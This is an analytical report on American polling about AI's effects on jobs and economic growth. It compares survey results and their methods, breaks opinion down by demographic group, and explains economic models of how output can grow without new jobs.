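The way CivicScience finds its respondents may matter too. Mercer's work on bogus respondents suggests that careless answers make rare opinions look more common, and optimism about AI and jobs is rare. In a May 2026 CBS News poll of 2,064 adults, 18% expected AI to increase the number of available jobs, 65% expected a decrease and 17% expected no effect (CBS News, 2026). The share of optimists was about three times what Gallup or Pew found. CBS used YouGov for an AI survey the year before (CBS News, 2025), and if it did so again, its respondents had signed up to take surveys. But the Fox News sample was random and had an even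 higher share of optimists, so opt-in sampling isn't the only possible cause.

Acquiescence bias would also make the Axios score less negative if people were agreeing or disagreeing with a hopeful statement. With a gloomy statement, the bias makes results more negative. In Verasight's *MPSA 2026 Omnibus Survey* (2026), 68% of the about 1,000 adults asked in May agreed that AI will cause widespread job losses. Correcting for the bias by subtracting half of the 14.7-point gap that Hill and Roberts found would still leave about 61% in agreement.

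### The economy

None of the results on the economy supports the +10 for growth. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 19% of 1,330 adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the economy over ten years, while 38% expected a negative one. In the Fox News poll, 27% of voters said AI helps the national economy and 42% said it hurts. The opt-in Economist/YouGov poll from February was the most negative of the three, with 17% positive answers and 45% negative ones, a net score of -28, according to Draeger.

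Still, people were less negative about the economy than about jobs, just as CivicScience's respondents were more hopeful about growth than about jobs:

| Survey | Growth or economy | Jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios and CivicScience | +10 | -30.4 | 40.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | -18.6 | -46.5 | 27.9 |
| Balara for Fox News | -15 | -35 | 20 |

Annenberg's respondents were also more likely to say they were not sure about the economy (17%) than about employment and jobs (7%). This fits the suspicion that some of CivicScience's answers on growth were guesses.

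An unrepresentative sample probably can't explain the whole difference between Axios's +10 and Annenberg's -18.6. When Annenberg broke down its answers by party, age and use of AI, no group had more positive than negative answers on the economy. Even among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 28% were positive and 34% negative. If CivicScience had surveyed only these heavy users, Annenberg's question would still have produced a score of about -6.

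Americans also accept some hopeful claims about AI. Annenberg asked about 13 areas, and for medical research and discoveries, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. That was the only area with a positive score, but it shows that people who dislike much of what AI does can still expect it to achieve something. Economic growth could be another example.

### Is faster growth the same as a better economy?

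Faster growth means output rises more quickly, but when people judge whether something is good for the economy, they may also think of jobs, pay, prices and how widely the gains are shared. A person who expects a jobless boom could therefore agree that AI will speed up growth and also say it will hurt the economy. Polls on the economy contradict the idea that most Americans think AI will make the country better off, but they don't directly contradict the +10.

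Differences in wording may explain why two polls seem to disagree about AI and US competitiveness. In the Fox News poll, AI's effect on US competitiveness with other countries was the only item with a positive score, at +6. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's August report gives "U.S. competition with China" a net score of -37.7, but an earlier Annenberg report lists the same answers under "Relations between the United States and China". People who think AI will make American companies more competitive may well expect it to worsen relations with China.

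We can use the jobs scores to roughly estimate how much of Axios's growth score comes from asking about growth instead of the economy. Axios's jobs score is 16.1 points above Annenberg's. If CivicScience's sample and answer format caused this difference and raised the growth score by the same amount, growth would have scored -6.1 in a survey like Annenberg's. That is 12.5 points above Annenberg's score for the economy, and the difference in wording could account for this gap.

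With the Fox News figures, the same method would give a different corrected growth score, +5.4, because Axios's jobs score is only 4.6 points above Fox's. The method assumes that the jobs questions measured the same thing and that opinion didn't change between the surveys, and neither assumption is quite true. The method suggests that Americans were closely divided on whether AI will speed up growth.

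### Surveys that asked the same people about both

The Fox News poll asked the same 1,001 voters both questions. Since 27% said that AI helps the economy and 21% said that it helps job creation, at least 6% and at most 27% must have said that it helps the economy but not job creation.

Annenberg asked its two questions several months apart, but 1,241 people took part in both surveys. If we ignore the few who took part in only one, between 7.5% and 19% expected a positive impact on the economy without expecting one on jobs.

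An estimated one in five people in the Axios poll expected a jobless boom, which is within the Fox News range but slightly above Annenberg's. These ranges leave out anyone who expects AI to speed up growth but considers the result bad for the economy, so they probably understate the share who expect a jobless boom. Annenberg could narrow its range by matching each person's two answers. Opinions seem stable enough for this to be worthwhile. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys on AI's overall impact on the US was 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

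Berkowitz's contrast between collective and individual effects doesn't fit the Fox News poll either. Voters were negative by 15 points about AI's effect on the national economy, but by only 4 points about its effect on their personal lives.

In May 2026, YouGov asked a stricter question than Axios did, whether economic gains would "benefit everyone". Young adults were more likely than older Americans to believe this, but also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on (YouGov, 2026). This resembles the combination in Axios's headline, although the young people who expected the gains may not be the ones who worried about jobs.

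The most direct evidence could come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues), which asked people for numerical forecasts. It surveyed 401 members of the public, along with economists and other experts, between October 2025 and February 2026. Among other things, they forecast labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and the growth of gross domestic product (total output). The typical member of the public expected participation to fall slightly.

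Counting the people who forecast both faster growth and lower participation would give a rough estimate of how common the expectation is. It would be rough because participation also falls when more people retire, and because the forecasts are about the whole economy, not only AI's effect on it.

### How Americans feel about AI in general

The low overall index agrees with other surveys. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data. He left out opt-in polls because they can be biased. Negative views were more common than positive ones in all five surveys, but the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

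Three of the surveys included a middle option. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In Gallup's, 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% thought it does more good than harm and 52% said the two were equal. In Annenberg's June and July survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over ten years, 18% expected a positive one and 35% expected an equal mix.

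When polls offered no middle answer, many more people gave a positive view. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 57% said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good. Strong opinions were much more one-sided, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and only 2% "extremely good", according to Roser.

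The order of the answers is unlikely to explain Pew's result. Pew Research Center (2026) varies whether "excited" or "concerned" comes first, so a tendency to choose the first answer shouldn't favor either one.

The Ipsos poll is the best check on CivicScience's timing and sample. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from its probability panel between 9 and 13 October, in the middle of CivicScience's survey period. Its net score of -15 would be 42.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, very close to the Axios index's 41.8. Some of that closeness is luck, because the Ipsos figure comes from one question and the index from six. But such a close match would be less likely if CivicScience's sample had been far more hostile or friendly to AI than the public.

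Berkowitz suggests that criticism of the AI boom as jobless may be contributing to the negative mood. Jobs are clearly part of it, but other concerns are at least as strong. Privacy was the most negative item in both the Annenberg and Fox News surveys, with net scores of -62.8 and -50. Children's safety online also scored slightly lower than jobs in the Annenberg survey. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Roser.

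Many people also want AI to develop more slowly. In a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October, 64% said AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63%, with 2% saying progress was too slow. These answers don't necessarily show a negative outlook, since a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still want more time to adapt to it.

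### How opinion has changed since 2021

Surveys that repeated their questions over several years support Berkowitz's remark that sentiment "continues to run so negative". A single reading of the index could not support it, because it covers only one point in time. The table gives the percentage of adults who chose the negative answer each year.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Fewer jobs in 20 years (Pew) | Fewer jobs in 10 years (Gallup) | Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac) |
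|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | – | 75% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 64% | 75% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | – | 73% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 71% | 79% | 70% |

General concern rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly changed. The 2021 figure is slightly less comparable than the rest because Pew defined AI in that year's question and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that can't explain the jump in 2023. In Gallup's polls, however, the share who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

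Pessimism about jobs was common before the recent rise. Marken and Nicola reported in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* that 75% of respondents to the 2023 Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce jobs, 19% expected no effect and 6% expected more jobs. Pessimism rose between 2025 and 2026, after two years with little change.

Quinnipiac found a much larger increase, 14 points in 11 months. Its 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 survey's margin was similar, the margin on the change would be about 4.7 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The share expecting more job opportunities fell from 13% to 7% over the same period.

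The share of optimists in Pew's surveys was 5% in both 2024 and 2026. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share who were unsure fell from 16% to 14%. If CivicScience's respondents shifted in the same way, people who used to give a neutral answer on jobs would now give a negative one, and the net score would fall even though the share of optimists stayed the same.

There is no comparable trend for the economy. Annenberg asked about it in the spring and left it out of the summer survey.

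Annenberg's repeated questions show how the index could change for reasons unrelated to jobs or growth. Between its two surveys, people's expectations of how AI would affect the US overall didn't clearly change. But opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%, which lowered the net score by 18.7 points. If the AI Sentiment Index weights its six questions equally, an equally large drop in its data center score would lower the index by about 1.6 points, even if all other answers stayed the same.

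## Who expects job losses, and why?

Most Americans in every age group expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pessimism has grown fastest among young adults, and Democrats now worry more than Republicans about losing work to AI. Far fewer people say their own job is at risk than expect losses across the country. Weak hiring and news of layoffs probably explain some of the recent rise in pessimism, but neither explains why three quarters of Americans already expected losses in 2023.

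### Age

Adults under 30 used to be less pessimistic about AI and jobs than middle-aged people. They had caught up by June 2026, when 73% expected fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024, according to McClain and Park. The table compares these expectations with general concern about AI.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 |
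|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

People's views on AI's effect on jobs seem partly separate from their views on AI as a whole. Americans aged 65 and over are the most concerned about AI in daily life but the least likely to expect fewer jobs. Among those aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by 9 points in two years while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 3 points.

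Age matters more when the question is about a person's own work. In August 2026, Gallup asked workers whether they worried that technology would make their job obsolete. More than a third of those aged 18 to 44 did, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). Older workers may worry less partly because they are closer to retirement. A 62-year-old accountant can expect AI to eliminate most accounting jobs without worrying about her own if she plans to retire soon.

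### Party

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The share of all adults who were more concerned barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so concern must have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats.

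In 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that in June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned that advances in AI could put jobs in their household at risk. In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Only the Reuters/Ipsos question was about jobs, so the larger gap between the parties in September may have more to do with other risks.

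The change of president in January 2025 is a likely cause. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. In the meantime, it notes, the new administration had promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. Democrats had also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

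But Democrats may be gloomier about the economy when a Republican is president, and that could affect their answers about household jobs whatever they think of AI. Party loyalty also can't explain the views of independents. In April, 64% of them had an unfavorable view of AI, slightly more than the 61% of Democrats who did, according to Fox News (2026).

### Education

College graduates are more hopeful than other workers about what AI will do for them, but no less afraid of losing their jobs to it. In a June survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, nearly half of workers with a degree believed AI would help them and improve their job, but only one in five workers with a high school education or less agreed (Ipsos, *American workers assess AI impact*, 2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of graduates used AI frequently, compared with 34% of people without a degree.

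In Gallup's August survey, however, 29% of graduates and 25% of other workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. The 4-point difference could be due to chance. When worry among graduates rose in 2023, Gallup linked it to AI's ability to do knowledge-based work such as writing code. Workers can be both hopeful and worried about AI, because a tool that makes a programmer faster may also let her employer manage with fewer programmers.

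### Fears for the country and for oneself

The share of people who fear AI's effect on jobs varies from about 18% to more than 70%, depending mainly on what the pollster asks. The lowest figures come from questions about the respondent's own job. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried about their job becoming obsolete, up seven points in a year. Another Gallup survey found that 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, according to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*.

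Other pollsters got much higher figures for questions that sound similar. About 70% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). The testing organization ETS and The Harris Poll found that 58% of workers feared becoming obsolete because they lacked skills, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won’t Keep Up* (2026). In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos found that more than 70% of Americans were worried about jobs in general, according to Davis's *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (2025).

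| Survey | Who answered | What the question was about | Share worried or expecting losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (McClain and Park) | All adults | US jobs over 20 years | 71% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025 (Davis) | All adults | Jobs in general | Over 70% |
| The Center Square | Registered voters | AI replacing them at work | About 70% |
| ETS and Harris (Ohio Manufacturers' Association) | Workers | Becoming obsolete for lack of skills | 58% |
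| Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 (Europe Sun) | All adults | Jobs in the household | 53% |
| Gallup (Saad) | Workers | Own job becoming obsolete | 27% |
| Gallup (SAN) | Employees | Own job disappearing within five years | 18% |

The table is not a reliable ranking of how worried different groups are, because the answer options alone can make a large difference. Gallup (2023) asked workers whether they were "worried or not worried" about each of several things happening to them personally in the near future. Someone with mild doubts had to pick one, and may well have picked "not worried". The Center Square's poll let people say they were "somewhat concerned", and 34% did. Another 36% were "very concerned", which is much closer to Gallup's 27% than the combined 70% is.

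The household question counts fears about several people at once. Suppose 27% of workers worry about their own job and are equally likely to worry about a partner's. If the two worries were independent, the share with at least one of them would be

1 − (1 − 0.27)² = 47%

This is close to the 53% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, even though nobody in the example is more anxious than Gallup's respondents. The worries are probably correlated in real households, which would lower the figure, while working children would raise it. The 53% may also include people who were only slightly worried, since Europe Sun describes another 37% as "not worried at all".

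The surveys also cover different time frames. Someone who expects AI to replace her in 15 years should count as a pessimist in a survey about the next 20 years, but not in one about the near future. ETS and Harris also asked about a lack of skills, which can make someone obsolete without any AI.

### How much has personal worry grown?

Gallup's question about obsolescence is useful mainly because Gallup has repeated it since 2017. The share of workers who worried about obsolescence was 13% in 2017, 22% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. In 2023, more workers worried about cuts to their benefits (31%) than about obsolescence, and about as many worried about layoffs (20%).

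The increase since 2017 is clear, at about twice its margin of error, but the seven-point jump in the last year is less clear. The 2026 result comes from 507 workers (Gallup, 2026). If the 2025 sample was similar in size, the margin of error on the change would be about 5 points for simple random samples. Gallup's stated margins are about 1.4 times as wide as those for a simple random sample, probably because of weighting, so the margin on the change is roughly 7 points, the same size as the change itself.

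The difference between younger and older workers is larger than chance would normally produce, even with samples of around 250 each.

### Young adults who say AI took a job

In the Axios-Generation Lab poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, conducted in late July and early August 2026, 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI. Another 24% said they knew someone who had, and 61% said they didn't, according to Axios.

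The first two figures are hard to reconcile if both are accurate. If a share *p* of people have lost a job to AI, and each respondent knows about the working lives of *k* others, then the chance of knowing at least one such person is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 3%, knowing nine people is enough for a 24% chance of hearing about a lost job, and knowing 50 raises the chance to 78%. Most young adults know more than nine people well enough to hear if one lost a job, so either the losses are concentrated in certain social circles or 3% is too high.

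The 3% also looks high compared with what employers report. This age group includes roughly 75 million Americans, so 3% would be more than two million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 54,836 cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and another 101,743 in the first half of 2026, according to KRDO (2026). The total is less than a tenth of two million, and it includes workers of all ages.

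Employers may not reveal that AI was the reason for a layoff, and small businesses rarely announce cuts. Freelancers can lose work without being laid off. Europe Sun quotes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer who lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI played a role. A poll can't check whether she is right. The 3% also represents only about 32 respondents, so a few careless answers could account for much of it.

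In *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell (2026) describe how Gallup asked people who were unemployed because of a layoff to give the main reason in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation. This figure may be too low, because many mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, which AI could have influenced without their knowing. But Gallup's question was more cautious than the Generation Lab question because it didn't suggest AI as an answer.

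### Do people judge the country more harshly than their own lives?

People are often more pessimistic about the country than about their own circumstances, as in CivicScience's economic surveys. The low figures for personal job loss seem to fit this pattern.

But people can answer this way without bias. If everyone believed that AI would eliminate one in ten jobs and that every worker was equally at risk, they should all say that AI will lead to fewer jobs, and each should think their own job 90% likely to survive. In a poll, 100% would expect losses for the country and perhaps nobody would expect to lose their own job, even though every answer followed from the same forecast.

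A pollster could test whether people are too optimistic about themselves by asking what percentage of current jobs AI will eliminate within five years, and how likely their own job is to be among them. If workers on average expected 20% of jobs to go but put the risk to their own at only 10%, that would be evidence of bias, provided the sample matched the workforce.

This explanation also does little to account for the result in Axios's headline. The questions about growth and job creation are both about the country, so a habit of judging the country harshly should lower both scores.

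### Gloom about hiring

Many Americans think it is hard to find work, and they may blame AI for it. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents to an autumn 2026 Pew survey were very concerned that people who want to work can't find jobs, the highest share since Pew began asking. In September, people surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their chance of finding a new job within three months, if they lost their current one, at 46% on average.

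Young adults fit this explanation well. They are more likely than older people to be looking for a first job, and their pessimism about AI and jobs rose the most. In the Generation Lab poll, 78% said a job search would be somewhat or very difficult. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling firm, thinks young people are unhappy with the economy and politics in general and that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

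The timing fits less well. General concern about AI jumped between late 2022 and 2023, when concern about finding work was steady. Over the next three years, only concern about finding work rose:

| Period | Very concerned that people can't find work | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 29% | 38% |
| 2023 | 27–30% | 52% |
| Late summer 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| Summer 2026 | 44% | 52% |

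Expectations about jobs track concern about finding work a little more closely. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, while concern about finding work rose by about 4 points. But pessimism about AI and jobs was already common in 2023, before most of the rise in that concern.

The New York Fed's measure is another problem for this explanation. It hit a record low of 43.1% in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Americans' confidence in landing a job has hit a record low*, and had recovered slightly by the following September, but workers' fear of becoming obsolete was higher in August 2026 than a year earlier. According to Fortune's headline, baby boomers are the most worried about finding work, yet Americans over 65 are the least likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employment site Glassdoor, says in the same article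 that workers with lower incomes or no degree are often more vulnerable to swings in the economy. If hiring were the main reason for fear of AI, these workers should worry more than graduates about becoming obsolete, but in Gallup's survey non-graduates did not.

The influence could also run in the other direction. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be weakening people's confidence in the job market. If so, the fear would be partly causing the pessimism about hiring that is supposed to explain it.

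The impression that companies are doing well but not hiring could explain the gap in the Axios poll better than a general bad mood, which would make people pessimistic about growth as well as jobs. In autumn 2026, unemployment claims were very low but hiring was weak, so people who assumed this would continue might expect growth without new jobs.

### Layoff news and executives' warnings

According to the Challenger figures, employers attributed almost twice as many job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, and AI was the most common reason they gave from March to June. Zillman (2026), in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe*, quotes Melody Wilding, an executive coach, who says her clients' worries seem to spike when big companies announce layoffs. Her clients are corporate professionals who sought career help, so they may react more strongly than most people.

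News can make these losses look more common than they are, because most people don't see the total number of layoffs when they read that a software company is replacing staff with AI. James and Pendell cite official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. That rate would mean 11.4 million in six months, and the cuts employers attributed to AI would be about 0.9% of the total. The comparison is rough because employers may announce cuts long before they make them.

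Jobs that AI creates also get less attention than jobs it eliminates. A company that lays off 1,000 people and cites AI makes a good headline. If cheaper software helps 1,000 small businesses hire one person each, nobody is likely to call those AI jobs, and the people hired may not know AI played a part.

The news may have made pessimism worse, but it can't have created most of it, because in 2023 so many people already expected fewer jobs. We also don't know whether people believe the news or just look for stories that confirm what they already think. Executives' warnings are even harder to assess, because they often appear alongside layoff announcements. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could randomly assign people to read a warning from an AI executive, a report of AI layoffs or an unrelated article, and then ask them all whether AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.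 Differences between the groups would show how much each kind of message changes opinion immediately after reading.

### Experience with AI at work

Workers who use AI often are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analyzed four waves of Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. But only about 3% to 4% of all workers thought this in most waves.

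Makridis suggests that frequent users see AI take over parts of their work and start to feel expendable. He also found more fear in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks at least as well as a person. This supports the idea that workers' fears reflect what AI can do, but it also offers another explanation for why users worry more than non-users. A translator may both use AI often and worry about her job because AI can do much of her work, and she might worry just as much if she never used it.

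Management also seems to matter. Workers who strongly agreed that they felt respected or that their organization cared about their wellbeing were six to seven points less likely to fear losing their job to AI. The link between frequent AI use and this fear was 6.8 points weaker among workers who gave respect the highest rating, and 11.1 points weaker among those who felt their organization cared.

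These last two differences hold when Makridis follows the same workers over time, so stable traits such as pessimism can't explain them. But if a company introduces AI, plans layoffs and starts treating its staff worse at the same time, workers may be reacting to the planned layoffs rather than to their managers. Gallup sells employee surveys and management training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that good managers reduce fear.

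Frequent AI users may be more afraid of job losses than their situation warrants. James and Pendell found that 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people who still had jobs. In the technology industry, workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off as those who used it more often. Learning to use AI might protect workers, but companies may also have had other reasons to keep the people whose roles involved AI.

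Only 28% of employed people use AI frequently, according to James and Pendell, so experience with AI can't explain why most Americans expect job losses. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less negative than other Americans about AI's effect on the economy. They may be impressed enough by AI to think it will both help the economy and threaten their own work.

### Do people think the gains will go to owners?

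People who believe that companies profit from AI by employing fewer people have a reason to expect both economic growth and job losses. In their view, the economy grows because AI makes production cheaper, and the owners keep what they used to pay in wages. General pessimism, by contrast, would make people doubt growth too.

Many people worry about how AI's gains will be shared. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality in a survey of 37 countries. The pessimism about jobs is so widespread that it suggests American party politics and the US hiring slump can't be the only causes. Young Americans are also suspicious of the economic system more broadly. In the Generation Lab poll, 47% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68% for socialism.

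Beschloss doubts that these answers reflect much thought about economic models, and sees them more as a wish to shake things up. People can also expect AI to increase inequality without reducing the number of jobs. For example, everyone might stay employed while pay rises only for those who build and own AI systems. The best test would be to ask the same people about growth, jobs and who will get the gains. If beliefs about owners' gains matter, then among people with the same view of growth, those who expect owners to get most of the gains should be more likely to expect fewer jobs.

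## How can an economy grow without adding jobs, and do economists expect it?

An economy grows without adding jobs when output per hour rises at least as fast as total output. AI could cause this by taking over tasks faster than people find new ones. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, economists largely agreed that AI would raise productivity but disagreed about jobs. Few predicted a large rise in unemployment, and only a minority expected AI to add jobs.

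### The arithmetic of growth

Total output equals the number of jobs, times the hours worked per job, times the output per hour. As long as the changes are small, the growth rates simply add up:

output growth ≈ job growth + growth in hours per job + productivity growth

Suppose hours per job stay the same and output grows by 3% a year. If productivity grows by 1.5%, the number of jobs also grows by 1.5%, or 2.4 million a year in a country with 160 million jobs. If productivity grows by 3%, the same output growth requires no new jobs. If it grows by 4%, the economy loses about 1% of its jobs a year while output is still growing.

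If hours per job fall, the number of jobs can grow even when productivity rises as fast as output. With 3% output growth, 3% productivity growth and a 1% fall in hours per job, the number of jobs still grows by 1%. Western countries have taken some of their past productivity gains as shorter hours. The economist Chandar estimates in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that people there worked around 40% more in the mid-19th century than they do today.

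The formula also makes the October poll answers look less strange. Suppose that without AI, output would grow by 2% a year, productivity by 1.5% and jobs by 0.5%. If AI adds one percentage point to both productivity growth and output growth, jobs still grow by 0.5%. AI has then made the economy grow faster without creating extra jobs, so a respondent who said yes to faster growth and no to more jobs would be right about both. Job growth would stop if AI added one point to productivity growth but only half a point to output growth.

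But the formula is true by definition, so it can't explain why any of this happens. Productivity rises when an employer gives its staff better tools, but also when it lays off a tenth of them and the rest produce as much as the full staff did.

### Tasks, machines and people

Much of the economic research on automation uses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who think of production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three ways in which technology changes the demand for workers:

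- Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect).
- Production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect).
- New tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect).

In a hypothetical firm, 100 people prepare 1,000 tax returns a week. Half of them enter data and half advise clients. The firm buys software that does all of the data entry, so it no longer needs the 50 people who did that work. It can now charge less, which attracts people who used to do their own taxes. If the number of returns rises to 1,200 a week, the firm needs 60 advisers instead of 50. It also needs 15 people to check the software's work, which is a new task.

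| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns per week | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Staff entering data | 50 | 0 |
| Staff advising clients | 50 | 60 |
| Staff checking the software | 0 | 15 |
| Total staff | 100 | 75 |

Output has risen by 20% and employment has fallen by 25%. The firm now needs 62.5 workers per 1,000 returns, so it would have to prepare 1,600 returns a week to employ 100 people again. Whether it can do this depends on how many more returns customers buy when prices fall. If wages were its only cost and it passed all of the savings on to customers, it would keep all 100 jobs only if they spent at least as much in total on tax returns as before.

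For a whole economy, the condition involves wages too. Total pay is labor's share of output multiplied by output, and dividing it by average pay gives the number of jobs. In growth rates:

job growth ≈ output growth + growth in labor's share − growth in average pay

If output grows by 3%, labor's share of income falls by 2% (say from 60% to 58.8%) and average pay rises by 2%, the number of jobs falls by about 1%. Automation lowers labor's share by displacing workers from tasks, while the creation of new tasks for workers, called reinstatement, raises it. So employment falls during a boom when automation is fast, new tasks are scarce, and output grows too little to offset the lower share and any pay rises.

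A technology that barely lowers costs can be worse for jobs than one that lowers them sharply. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. That employee now handles the work of four, but a kiosk may be only slightly cheaper than a cashier, so prices hardly fall and customers have little extra money to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies. An AI system that made legal advice nearly free would displace many more people, but it would also leave clients with much more to spend.

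The two economists think the balance had turned against workers before current AI systems existed. They attribute slow US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### Growth from building data centers

AI can also raise output before anyone uses it to replace a worker. Gross domestic product (GDP) includes investment, so spending on a new data center counts towards GDP while companies are still building the center. Imported chips and equipment do not add to GDP, because it covers only domestic production.

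Building a data center employs electricians, welders and many others, but only for a few years. Suppose 2,000 people build one and 150 then run it. If it sells $3 billion of computing a year and spends $1 billion on electricity and other supplies, it adds $2 billion a year to GDP, or more than $13 million per employee. Most of this income goes to the owners and lenders who paid for the building and the chips.

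These numbers are invented, but the real projects are very large. According to Tawil, the largest technology companies are funding data centers that will use more power than Los Angeles, and by some measures only the railroads were a bigger infrastructure project relative to the size of the economy at the time.

Construction raises growth only while spending on it keeps increasing. In a $30 trillion economy, an increase from $400 billion to $550 billion a year adds half a percentage point to growth, before subtracting imports. If spending then stays at $550 billion, GDP remains higher but construction no longer adds to growth, and if spending falls, it reduces growth. So the public could be right that AI will speed up growth even if AI tools never make anyone more productive, but the faster growth wouldn't last.

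### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Economists' standard objection to predictions that machines will cause lasting job losses is that they assume a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. They call this assumption the lump-of-labor fallacy. ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) explains that savings from higher productivity go back into the economy as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices. When people spend those savings, they create other jobs, most of them in existing occupations. The tax firm's clients might spend their savings on restaurants or personal trainers, and those businesses would then hire some of the 25 people the firm no longer needs.

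The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in AI, makes the same argument in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. The historical record so far supports it. Tawil notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. The firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz also points out that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without catastrophic job losses (Fortune, 2026). That is weaker evidence, because for most of those years AI could recognize images but do little of what office workers do.

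The objection shows that AI won't necessarily reduce the number of jobs, but it doesn't rule that out. Even if human wants are unlimited, people may not care whether a human provides the goods and services they want. In the past, people moved to new tasks because machines couldn't do them. If AI can learn a new task about as quickly as a displaced worker can, the extra spending may go to more computing instead of more staff. In the hypothetical tax firm, better software might soon check its own returns, and employment would then fall from 75 to 60.

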